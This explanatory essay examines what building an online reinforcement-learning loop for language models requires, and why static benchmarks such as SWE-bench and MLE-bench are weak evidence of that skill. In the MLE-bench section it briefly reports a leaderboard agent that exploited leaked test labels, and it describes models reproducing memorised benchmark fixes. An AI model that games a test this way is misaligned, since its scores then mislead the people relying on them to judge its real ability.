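# Why static benchmarks overstate AI agents' ability to engineer online reinforcement-learning systems

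## What must an engineer build to train a model by online reinforcement learning?

AI agents are language models that use tools, such as files, a command line and the web, to finish a task without step-by-step human direction. They score well on benchmarks that grade a finished product, such as a code patch, a file of predictions or a fine-tuned model. These scores may be weak evidence that an agent can engineer online reinforcement learning (online RL), in which a model acts, receives a reward for a whole sequence of actions, is updated and acts again.

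*Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing benchmarks are largely static, and that an agent can earn strong results on them with simpler training methods without showing whether it could have built the cycle of acting and updating. Judging this claim requires some knowledge of what that cycle consists of.

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that turn text into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers first set the weights by training the model on vast amounts of text. Later training is called post-training, and in some recent benchmarks an agent does this work. The agent receives a smaller model, called the target model, and has to make it better at some task. Like a human engineer, it can do this in two main ways.

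Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example outputs from a dataset. The engineer gathers prompts with good responses, often written by people or by a stronger model. The training program adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model gives to each token of a response. It does this by minimising the next-token loss, which is the sum of −log π(token | all the text before it), where π stands for the model's probabilities. Because the dataset exists before training starts and stays the same throughout, an engineer can read it, clean it and run the same script on it twice.

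In online RL, the engineer supplies tasks and a way to score attempts, and the model produces its own training data by attempting the tasks rather than learning from a prepared file. Researchers call the model in this role a policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next action given what has happened so far.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced an RL method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives one formula that covers both SFT and GRPO. Both methods compute the change to the weights that would make the tokens in a piece of text more likely, then multiply that change by a coefficient. SFT takes the text from the fixed dataset and always uses a coefficient of 1, while GRPO uses text generated by the current policy and a coefficient that depends on the reward. The GRPO coefficient can be negative, which makes the policy less likely to generate that text again.

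The source of the training text affects the result by itself. The DeepSeek researchers fine-tuned a small mathematics model on its own correct answers in two ways, taking the answers either from the starting model or from the model as it changed during training. The two versions did about equally well early on. Later the version trained on fresh answers was clearly ahead on both benchmarks, because by then the model had become different from the starting model that wrote the old answers.

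### Once round the loop

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simulator of household chores that is a convenient setting for seeing how online RL works. In its text version, the policy reads a description of a room, writes a command, and reads what happened. There are 3,553 training tasks of six types, such as cleaning an object and putting it somewhere. When a command fails, the simulator returns only the words "Nothing happens".

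*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) includes one such task, which is to heat some apple and put it in the fridge. The room has six cabinets, three countertops and a microwave, among other things, and the opening description contains no hint of where the apple is. The policy tries the garbage can, finds an apple there, takes it and heads for the microwave. Suppose the whole attempt takes 30 commands, including some mistakes. The attempt is one rollout, and its record (the observations, the commands and the outcome) is a trajectory.

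Much RL on language models is simpler than the household task. In the classic case, which Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, the policy reads one prompt, writes one response, and the episode ends. In the household task, each command changes what the policy sees next, so two versions of a model that start from the same task can end up in quite different situations. *Reach or Solve?* (2026) makes this point about comparing SFT models with RL models. The engineer therefore has to keep a live environment running throughout training.

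The engineer writes a wrapper around the simulator with two functions. The first begins the cycle by resetting the simulator to a chosen task and returning the first description. The second takes a command and returns the new description, a reward and a flag for whether the episode has ended. Wang and Ammanabrolu connected all their environments through these two functions. The wrapper also has to run many copies of the simulator in parallel, start several of them from the same task, and keep working when one hangs.

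Next, the engineer needs an inference engine, a program that generates text quickly, to run the policy's current weights while a training program holds the copy it will update. The ALFWorld experiments in *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) used 16 tasks per update and 8 rollouts per task, with at most 50 turns each, on four high-end GPUs. That makes 128 rollouts per update. If each takes 30 commands, the engine must generate 3,840 commands before each update. The engineer's code launches the engine, sets its sampling randomness, and divides memory between generation and training.

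To collect rollouts, the engineer must write a program that connects the engine to the simulator. On each turn, the program combines the task, the history so far and the latest observation into a prompt, requests text from the engine, extracts the command, passes it to the simulator and appends the simulator's reply to the history. It stops when the task succeeds or the turns run out. The update uses the exact tokens and the probabilities the policy gave them, so the program must save the tokens and either save the probabilities or be able to recompute them.

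A trajectory mixes text that the policy wrote with text from the simulator, and only the policy's own tokens should count in training. Wang and Ammanabrolu mask out the rest, a step that is easy to get wrong. Without the mask, the update would reward or punish the policy for room descriptions it did not write.

The engineer must also score each rollout. The simulator tracks whether a hot apple is in the fridge, so the simplest rule gives 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), a rollout that uses up its turns without success also earns zero. A single score for the whole rollout is called a trajectory-level reward.

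The scoring code for ALFWorld is short, but on other tasks the choice of reward can decide whether training works at all. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a model with 8 billion parameters on programming tasks. Its success rate rose from 4% to only 4.2% when they rewarded it only for passing the full test suite, but reached 22% when they rewarded it for the share of tests passed.

A raw reward of 1 or 0 is not yet a good training signal, because success on an easy task means less than success on a hard one. RL methods therefore convert rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse a rollout went than the policy's usual performance. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second model to estimate that usual performance, and the second model is typically about as large as the first. GRPO does without it. It runs the same task several times and compares the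 rollouts with one another:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. If four rollouts of the apple task earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The successful rollout gets 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The other common definition of the standard deviation, which divides by n − 1, would give +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things the estimate depends on.

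Rarer successes count for more. One success in a group of eight gets about +2.65.

When the only reward comes at the end, every action in the trajectory receives the same advantage (*ReMaRL*, 2026). All 30 commands in the successful rollout get +1.73, so a pointless trip to an empty drawer gets as much credit as the command that picked up the apple. The useful commands accumulate more credit only over many groups, as they appear more often in rollouts that succeed. This is a good part of why long tasks are harder to train on than short ones.

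The update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative advantages. For each token, the training program divides the probability under the new weights by the probability under the weights that generated it, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. It also clips the ratio to limit how much one batch can change the policy. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on large-scale RL from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of a token that had probability 0.01. With the usual limit of 0.2, raising its probability above 0.012 does not improve the objective further. Many versions add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of the model. The engineer needs code for this loss, the mask and the optimiser, and enough memory to process whole trajectories.

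After the update, the inference engine still holds the old weights. The engineer must send it the new ones and decide whether to pause generation during the transfer. Large systems often let generation continue, which means training on rollouts from a policy that is one or more updates out of date. *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong et al., 2025) describes how more delay keeps the hardware busier but can hurt learning, and how the right amount of delay varies by task.

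The updated policy then generates the data for the next batch of tasks. Because training is a closed loop, a fault in one part spreads to the rest. Some of the worst faults, such as a wrong mask or a weight transfer that did nothing, raise no error.

The loop also spends more of its time on rollouts than an SFT engineer would expect. *psRL* (Yu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) timed several agent workloads, including ALFWorld, and found that under plain trajectory-level training, rollouts took 53% to 72% of the run and updates took 19% to 32%. Rollouts also vary greatly in length. In some tasks, according to Sheng and colleagues, the longest 1% are at least ten times as long as the median, so most of the hardware may sit idle while the last few finish.

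### Why a weak model needs a warm-up

Suppose all four attempts at the apple task fail. The rewards and their mean are all 0, so every numerator in the formula is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. All four advantages are then 0, and the policy learns nothing from the group, although generating it took as much compute as any other. The same happens when all four attempts succeed.

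GRPO therefore learns only from groups that contain both success and failure. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of eight is mixed with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is about 34% at p = 0.05 and 98% at p = 0.6. In a batch of 16 tasks, the weaker policy gets a signal from five or six on average, and the stronger one from nearly all.

The 34% is a best case because it assumes that every task is equally hard. If the policy instead averages 5% by solving one task in ten half of the time and never solving the other nine, only about 10% of groups are mixed, and the policy gets no signal on the tasks it most needs to learn. More sampling helps, but only on tasks the policy sometimes solves. The method in *DAPO* discards uniform groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full, which at 34% means generating about three groups for each one it uses. *Reinforce-Ada*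 (2025) argues that with a fixed group size, this method mostly discards the hard prompts and so shifts training towards problems of medium difficulty.

The usual remedy is an SFT warm-up, a short stage of supervised fine-tuning before RL. It only has to teach the policy the format of a valid command and enough of the task for some rollouts to succeed.

There is decent evidence that SFT before RL matters in practice. Wang and Ammanabrolu's base model solved no ALFWorld tasks, so they first ran one pass of SFT on 300 examples. In TextWorld, a related text-game environment, a small model reached 85% success after 60 demonstrations and 400 RL episodes, compared with 88% after 5,000 episodes of RL alone. To account for the effort of collecting demonstrations, their comparison counted each one as ten episodes. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model that did badly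 on command-line tasks could not benefit from RL until after SFT. In *BAGEN* (2026), which trained models to estimate how much of a budget they would need, RL from scratch did not reliably learn even the answer format, and the policy collapsed into declaring every task impossible.

In the ALFWorld task from Chen and colleagues' *Agent^2 RL-Bench*, the target model started in this range, with a success rate of 5.97% (4.85% in the paper's revised version). The agent that did best on this task warmed the model up with SFT, then trained it using GRPO with live rollouts. How much of such a gain SFT alone could produce depends on the task.

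GRPO needs mixed groups, but they don't guarantee progress. On one of the simpler TextWorld settings, Wang and Ammanabrolu's smallest model began at 15%, which was high enough to produce a fair share of mixed groups. GRPO raised it only to 18%, while PPO raised the same model to 88%. An engineer with a flat GRPO curve would have had to work out whether the code, the settings or the method was the cause.

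### Writing, assembling and diagnosing

An engineer can have a working loop without having written one, which makes it hard to treat the ability to engineer online RL as a single skill. It involves at least three, and an agent might have one without the others.

An engineer who writes the loop from scratch must write the wrapper, the rollout program, and the code for the mask, the advantages, the loss and the weight transfer. None of these is very long in a minimal version. The harder part is keeping them consistent. For example, the tokens that the training program scores must be exactly the tokens that the inference engine produced.

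Assembling the loop from a library is a different and now much smaller job. The rllm library includes GRPO and ready-made sandboxes, and it lets users switch between several training backends with one flag. For ALFWorld, Infini-AI-Lab publishes a recipe for training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, with a script that starts both the task server and the training. An agent that finds this recipe has little left to design, though it must still install the environment and adapt the recipe to its hardware and model.

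RL libraries do not always handle the connection to the environment. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) used verl, a popular open-source RL library, but still needed a custom rollout loop and adapted prompt templates to connect ALFWorld to its own modified copy of verl. In a blog post on training agents, He, Wang and Li (2026) list tight integration with the environment among the things that distinguish agent training from RL on single responses. This integration also changes with every new task, so a library can help less with it.

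If the loop runs but the model improves too little or not at all, the engineer must still diagnose why. Settings alone can cause this. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained the same small model on the same TextWorld task with two strengths of KL penalty. After 30 epochs, it won 43% of games with the weaker penalty and 78% with the stronger. Keeping the stronger penalty and doubling the learning rates raised this to 90%. All of these were among their better configurations, and the ones they left out did substantially worse.

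The clearest published case is probably *DAPO*, whose researchers had a good library (verl), a standard method and a strong 32-billion-parameter model. Their first GRPO run scored 30 points on a mathematics competition, where DeepSeek had reached 47 with the same base model. To reach 50, they stopped penalising answers for running over the length limit, loosened the upper clipping limit, added a milder length penalty, changed how the loss weighted long answers, and finally filtered out groups of answers that all received the same reward. This last change produced the largest single gain, from 42 to 50. To gain those 20 points, the team had to monitor how varied the policy's answers were, how long they grew, and how many groups in each batch still provided a training signal, even though this was single-response training without a simulator.

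## What do SWE-bench, MLE-bench and similar benchmarks ask an agent to do?

The *DAPO* team found out what was wrong with its training run by watching a model change over many updates, whereas the benchmarks people usually cite as evidence of agents' engineering ability grade fixed outputs.

### SWE-bench: a patch that passes hidden tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives the agent a snapshot of an open-source Python project and an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers later resolved. The agent submits a patch, a set of edits to the code. The grading program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent never sees. The first group fails on the original code and passes if the patch resolves the issue. The second group already passes on the original code and must still pass, which catches patches that break something else. The task counts as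 solved only if every test passes.

AI companies have mostly quoted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version from 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks and kept 500, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

One of the 500 tasks comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Its login function queried the database even when the username was missing. The developers fixed this by adding two lines that make the function return early if the username or password is missing. Finding where to add them in a large codebase takes skill, but the task ends once the patch is correct. The agent doesn't train anything, and its patch doesn't affect the data it will see next. This is true even of the tasks from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where the agent repairs training code but doesn't have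 to train a useful model.

In the six months before OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, the best result rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out why progress had slowed, OpenAI had engineers audit 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. The audit implies about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score about 84%, so 80.9% is close to the highest score a model could get without luck or prior knowledge of the fixes.

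Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task text, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote out the fix for the Django task from memory when given the task's identifier and part of a sentence from its description. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) recounts an earlier manual check, which found that the issue text or the comments under it already contained the solution for about a third of successful patches.

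Contamination seems to help most on the hardest tasks. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the tasks it identified as contaminated and recomputed the scores of the top ten submissions. The scores fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms overall, but by more than 20% on tasks in the one-to-four-hour range. *SaltBench* (2026), a study of how working methods affect coding agents, stopped using SWE-bench Verified after Claude Sonnet 5 solved 13 of the first 15 tasks under both control conditions. Fifteen tasks is a small sample, but on two tasks that it failed to solve, the agent typed lines of the real fix before opening anything that could have shown them.

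OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It uses the same kind of hidden tests on longer tasks, and the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests so loose that an incomplete fix passes. Others test for details that the task description leaves out, which a model can get right only by guessing or by having seen the original code.

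These flaws are a reason to doubt SWE-bench as a measure of software engineering. They matter less for online RL, because even a flawless version would only require the agent to submit a patch.

### MLE-bench: a file of predictions

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the work of training models. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. The agent receives the competition's description, a labelled training set and an unlabelled test set, and in the standard set-up it has 24 hours and one GPU. It must produce its predictions with a separate model, not from its own knowledge, and submit them as a table in a CSV file.

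The grading code scores the file with the competition's metric and compares the result with the human leaderboard. In a competition with 1,000 teams or more, the top 10% earn at least a bronze medal and the top 5% at least a silver. With fewer than 250 teams, the top 40% earn at least a bronze. The main score is the share of attempts that win any medal.

MLE-bench's selection criteria leave little room for RL, presumably by accident. Each entry had to be a CSV file, and the training and test examples had to come from the same distribution, so that Chan and colleagues could make a new test set from the public training data where Kaggle had kept the original private. An online RL task fits neither criterion well, because it produces a policy that someone has to run, and its training data change with every update. Kaggle also hosts contests in which submitted programs play games against one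 another, which would suit RL, but the CSV rule excludes them. The MLE-bench competition closest to RL is probably one that involves predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred. A model that does this well could supply the reward for an RL run, but the competition doesn't require the agent to start one.

Winning a medal takes some skills that an RL engineer needs. Chan and colleagues mention preparing large datasets, managing long training scripts and debugging models that perform poorly. Debugging is easier than in online RL, though, because the dataset is fixed. An agent can set aside part of the training set, score each new model on it, and expect roughly the same score on the test set. If the score drops after an edit, the cause is the edit or chance. When the reward drops during an RL run, the cause may also be that the policy's behaviour has changed and is producing different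 data.

Scores on MLE-bench have risen quickly. The leaderboard in OpenAI's *mle-bench* code repository shows 17% for the best agent of October 2024. By February 2026 the highest entry was 77.8%, but its team had declared that the agent exploited leaked test labels. The best entry without such a declaration was 61.3%. Newer systems have since passed that score. *Pro^2 Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports medals in 70.7% of competitions within 24 hours and 76.0% within 48. *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reached 78.2%, or about 59 of the 75 competitions, in six hours. Two agents take turns on a shared set of files, and each turn begins with an empty context.

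Much of the rise seems to come from better models rather than from software designed for Kaggle. Li and colleagues ran two versions of a DeepSeek model on 16 of the competitions, using DeepSeek's own scaffold (the software around a model that runs its tool calls and manages its context). The older version had a medal rate of 16.7% and the newer one 77.1%. With the newer model, three scaffolds that other researchers had specialised for machine-learning tasks all did worse than DeepSeek's own, despite having two to four times as much time. The jump between model versions is far too large to put down to noise, even with only 16 competitions.

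Agents can still improve on the benchmark, since the 48-hour run by Chen, Peng and colleagues won gold in only about a quarter of the competitions. Four competitions also have known faults. In one, agents predict whether a request for free pizza will succeed, but OpenAI warns that a field in the data reveals the outcome. It says the files for the other three leak labels or make a near-perfect score trivial. Together the four are worth at most 5.3 percentage points, so they cannot explain the rise from 17%.

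Memorisation is harder to rule out. In 2024, Chan and colleagues rewrote all the competition descriptions to disguise their origin, and GPT-4o won medals at almost the same rate as before (8.4% against 8.5%). They cautioned that this does not guarantee the same result for later models. Kaggle's winning solutions are public, and a plagiarism detector would miss a model that benefits from knowing a solution's general strategy without copying its code.

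### MLAgentBench, PaperBench and RE-Bench

MLAgentBench is similar to MLE-bench but older and smaller. It gives the agent a simple, working solution to one of 13 machine-learning tasks. According to Chan and colleagues, the agent succeeds if it improves the result by at least 10%. Most of the tasks are supervised problems such as image classification, and none requires RL.

PaperBench and RE-Bench do contain some RL. In PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, the agent receives one of 20 recent machine-learning papers and must write code from scratch that reproduces its results. A language model then grades the code and its output against a rubric that divides the replication into many small items. Several of the papers are about RL, and fully replicating one of these requires a working training loop. However, the policies in those papers are mostly small networks that control simulated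 robots or play games, so the agent does not have to deal with the inference engine or much of the token handling that a language model needs. The agent can also earn points for code that looks correct even if the training run never worked, and readers cannot tell from the overall score which points it earned.

In 2024, the evaluation organisation METR released RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended research engineering tasks, such as making a piece of GPU code run faster. METR also timed human experts on these tasks. In one of them, the agent has to use RL to turn GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, into a chatbot. A judge model compares the chatbot's answers with those of a rival. Each episode is a single response, so the agent does not have to connect the training program to a live simulator. This is a real RL task, but it is only one of the seven.

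These exceptions show that some earlier benchmarks involve RL, so *Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen et al.) is right to call existing benchmarks "largely static" rather than simply static.

### Three ways to leave the loop untested

SWE-bench involves no model training, while MLE-bench has the agent train models on labelled data that don't change during the task. Because each training example comes with the right answer, the agent has no reason to let a model act and see what reward it gets.

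A third benchmark, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), allows RL but does not test the loop. It was designed to measure how well agents post-train language models. The agent receives a small model, a target benchmark, and ten hours on one GPU, may use any training method, and hands in the trained model. The targets are sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and medicine, not environments in which the model has to act, so an agent can find or generate good answers and fine-tune on them.

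Chen and colleagues observe that supervised fine-tuning alone yields strong results, but this is strictly true only of PostTrainBench. It does not apply to SWE-bench, where there is nothing to fine-tune, and it is misleading for MLE-bench, where supervised training is the task itself rather than a way to avoid something harder. Even on PostTrainBench, "strong" is relative, since the best agent averaged 41.8 in the results that Chen, Peng and colleagues compiled in November 2026, against 51.1 for the developers' own post-trained versions of the same models.

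A good SWE-bench score provides no direct evidence that an agent can engineer RL systems. A PostTrainBench run might provide some, since the agent may have built a GRPO loop with fresh rollouts. But an agent that used only SFT could have received the same score, so one would have to read the run's logs to see which method the agent used.

The table below shows which of the main parts of the loop each benchmark requires an agent to build. The last row adds *Agent^2 RL-Bench*, whose tasks range from training on fixed data to closed-loop online RL.

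| Benchmark | What the agent hands in | Must it collect rollouts? | Must it use a trajectory-level reward? | Must updated weights produce new rollouts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | A code patch | No | No | No |
| MLE-bench | A file of predictions | No | No | No |
| MLAgentBench | An improved solution | No | No | No |
| PaperBench | Code that replicates a paper | For the RL papers | Depends on the paper | For most of the RL papers |
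| RE-Bench | Code, a model or an answer | In one task of seven | In one task, for single responses | In one task of seven |
| PostTrainBench | A trained language model | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| *Agent^2 RL-Bench* | A trained language model | At the highest level | At the highest level | At the highest level |

### Training on a benchmark's tasks is a different matter

Many papers combine SWE-bench with RL, but they use SWE-bench-style tasks as environments for training coding models, so they don't contradict the table's top row. The tasks suit this purpose well because their hidden tests can supply the reward.

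Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,000 repository tasks in this format and 700 command-line tasks. On the repository tasks, the reward was the share of requested checks that a patch passed (0.25 for 3 of 12), or zero if it failed any test of existing behaviour, even if it passed every requested check. After about one pass through the tasks, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 60.1% to 64.8%.

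In this experiment, the coding model was the policy. Like any agent on SWE-bench, it read a request, edited some files and submitted the result. The researchers engineered the RL system. At each step they ran 128 rollouts in isolated sandboxes, masked out the text that came from tools, and replaced groups of rollouts in which a container had crashed. They also had to correct for a mismatch between the inference engine's probabilities and the training program's, and fit a trillion-parameter model onto 64 GPUs. A model could solve all 1,000 repository tasks without doing any of this, so although the tasks can help to train a model, solving them does not show that it could build the system that does the training.

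*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that is harder to classify. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on repair tasks, with a reward of 1 if the patch passed the tests and 0 otherwise. Ordinary GRPO raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 42.2% to 47.8%. In a second version, a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, worked as an agent during training, reading the policy's recent rollouts and rewriting the tools that the policy used. For example, when the policy began to run fewer tests before submitting, the agent changed the submission tool to run the related tests automatically. Together with written hints during training, these changes brought the score to 57.6%.

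GPT-5.6 Sol did real RL engineering here, since it diagnosed a problem that appeared only as the policy changed. But the researchers had built the loop and written the rule for deciding which of GPT-5.6 Sol's changes to keep. The 57.6% measures how well the small model repairs code with the new tools. GPT-5.6 Sol's own SWE-bench score would have been no evidence of whether it could do this work.

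MLE-bench can cause the same confusion, and training an agent on such tasks adds another layer of training. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) used RL on MLE-bench tasks to train a small model, which achieved the best result on 8 of the 12 tasks in the comparison. *Sage-A1.5* (Sage-A1.5 Team, 2026) turned old Kaggle competitions into training tasks, leaving out those that overlap with MLE-bench. In both projects, one kind of training runs inside the other. The policy does only the inner training, by writing a program that might fit an image classifier to labelled pictures. This inner training is supervised. The outer training is online RL because it uses the program's score to update the policy.

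Research on agents can also use RL terms without involving any training. Li and colleagues describe the alternating sessions of their two agents as a decision process with states, rewards and values, and derive conditions under which taking turns beats working alone. The rewards are improvements in the competition result. Li and colleagues don't use these rewards to update either agent's weights, which stay the same throughout.

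### The argument in premises

The designs of these benchmarks show that an agent can do well without building a closed loop. Whether an agent that wins medals in 59 Kaggle competitions could build one if asked is a further question, and the designs cannot answer it. A test can predict a skill that it does not contain, as when a mathematics exam predicts who will do well in physics. The case against static benchmarks therefore needs a premise about how far ability carries over, and this is the premise that critics have most reason to dispute. The argument is easiest to assess if it leaves out PaperBench and RE-Bench, which do contain some RL:

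1. To engineer online RL, an agent must get a closed loop to work, from rollouts to updated weights and back.
2. An agent can score highly on SWE-bench, MLE-bench and PostTrainBench without doing this. SWE-bench involves no training, MLE-bench provides fixed labelled data, and on PostTrainBench supervised fine-tuning does well.
3. If an agent can score highly on a test without using a certain skill, the score is weak evidence of that skill, unless the abilities behind the score reliably carry over to it.
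4. The abilities behind high scores on these three benchmarks do not reliably carry over to engineering online RL.
5. Therefore, high scores on these three benchmarks are weak evidence that an agent can engineer online RL.

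## What can go wrong in a live training loop without raising an error?

Ability on static benchmarks is less likely to carry over to online RL if the two kinds of work go wrong in different ways. On SWE-bench, the agent can often write a short script that reproduces the problem described in the issue, then run it again after the fix. A faulty training loop comes with no description of the problem, and it often runs to the end, saves a model and produces a reward curve that rises for a while, just as a correct loop does.

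In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) catalogued dozens of failures from small-scale RL runs and found that the silent ones wasted the most time, because their only symptom was a reward that never moved. Most controlled measurements of such faults come from researchers who were proposing a fix, so they had some reason to choose settings where the fault does a lot of damage.

### Two engines, two sets of probabilities

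The inference engine that generates rollouts and the program that trains on them load the same weights but compute with different code. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. As a result, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The update treats each token as a sample from the trainer's distribution, although it came from the engine's. The training data are therefore unintentionally off-policy, meaning that they come from a policy other than the one being trained.

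The gap between the engine's and the trainer's token probabilities is usually tiny. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example in which the engine generated "The problem states that there exist real numbers", while the trainer's most likely token after "states" was a colon followed by a line break. In a separate training run, the log-probabilities of the most extreme tokens differed by nearly 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

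To test whether such gaps matter, the researchers built an inference engine called VeXact, whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics twice, once with VeXact and once with vLLM, a standard engine, and kept everything else the same. With vLLM, the validation reward was 0.293 when the run began to degrade after step 280, and then fell to 0.067. With VeXact, it reached 0.534. This is strong evidence that rounding differences alone can ruin a run, at least on single-response mathematics problems.

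That model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The mismatch affects these models most. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a small rounding difference can change which sub-networks process a token, and the change spreads through all the later layers.

The usual fix multiplies each token's update by k = p/q, where p is the trainer's probability and q the engine's. This is importance sampling, and in principle it removes the bias at each token. In practice a few huge ratios make the update very noisy, so engineers cap k at a fixed value. Yu and colleagues show that a fixed cap treats tokens unevenly. They write the ratio as

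k = p + (1 − p)·exp(ε)

where ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token. Suppose ε = 1. If the trainer gives the token a probability of 0.5, k is about 1.86, but if it gives 0.99, k is only about 1.02. The same disagreement reaches the cap for an uncertain token and slips under it for a confident one. Their alternative is a cap that tightens as p rises, and it gave the best average on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models they tested.

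Standard monitors can miss the problem. In a GRPO run that VeXact reports for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, while the KL estimates, which measure how far the policy has moved, stayed close to those of the healthy run. The estimates compared the trainer's new probabilities with its old ones and did not use the inference engine's probabilities.

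Unit tests of the loss function would pass here, because the function is correct. A more useful test would give both programs the same tokens and compare the probabilities. But the average gap is small even in runs that collapse, so it is hard to set a failure threshold in advance. A held-out score at the end would reveal the collapse, but not the rounding that caused it. If the agent had submitted the model from step 280, the score would have looked normal.

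### Training on the wrong tokens

*ReToolSQL* (2026) points out that without a mask over the environment's text, a policy learning to query databases would get credit for memorising the rows the database returned. The masked text must still stay in the prompt because the policy needs to read it.

In *Tool-Star* (2025), removing the mask quickly drove the reward of a 3-billion-parameter model that used several tools down to −1. The paper notes that earlier work with a single tool had found otherwise, so the damage seems to depend on the task. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) reports that including terminal output in the SFT loss led to better results after later RL. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because SFT on this text teaches the model what its commands tend to produce, whereas RL can also push the model away from the text.

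A masking error can also come from a library rather than the engineer's own code. Verma lists a bug in verl, the library that the *DAPO* team used. When a rollout ended without an end-of-text token, verl counted padding (filler tokens that bring all sequences to the same length) as part of the policy's answer. The padding then affected the loss, the advantages and the KL penalty throughout the run.

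Even with a correct mask, the trainer may receive different tokens than the policy generated. Agents usually exchange text messages with the inference engine, and *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) explains that converting tokens to text and back may not recover the original tokens. A policy might generate "The" as two tokens, "T" and "he", while the tokenizer encodes the same word as one. The trainer would then update the policy using a token it never generated.

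Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured the effect of re-tokenization by splitting tokens on purpose. Splitting leaves the text unchanged, yet on a small model learning addition, splitting about one token in 25 moved the update 0.556 times as far as replacing the whole batch with different data. But when they decoded and re-encoded real rollouts, at most 0.08% of tokens changed. They also compared 18 pairs of full training runs, with a tenth of the tokens split in one run of each pair. The unsplit run finished ahead in 14 pairs, but the confidence interval for the average difference in accuracy included zero. Re-tokenization of this kind is probably a minor fault in most runs.

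Chat templates, which format messages before the model reads them, can do more harm. According to *Miles v0.1* (2026), a template may delete the policy's earlier reasoning or rewrite its tool calls between turns, so the trainer updates the policy on "a trajectory that never occurred". *Miles v0.1* and *ProRL Agent* (2026) both address this by storing the token IDs when the policy generates them and passing them to the trainer unchanged.

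Ordinary software tests handle masking errors better than any other silent fault. An engineer can check that the mask is as long as the token sequence, that it covers at least some tokens, and that it excludes all tool output. Verma also recommends printing one trajectory with its mask and reading it, which takes about thirty seconds. A held-out score would catch a collapse like the one in *Tool-Star*, but a milder masking error would only make a good model slightly worse.

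### Rollouts from old weights

Large systems accept some out-of-date rollouts because waiting for fresh ones wastes GPU time. *ThunderSync* (Kang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured synchronous training runs in which the training GPUs sat idle for 49.5% of each step, waiting for rollouts and rewards.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, tested an extreme case of staleness. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, and left the engine generating the rollouts on its initial weights for all 40 steps. Training with fresh rollouts raised accuracy from 8.2% to 46.5%, but the same basic update with stale rollouts lowered it to 0.2%. With importance sampling, training on stale rollouts reached 20.9%, and an improved version of the method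 reached 32.0%.

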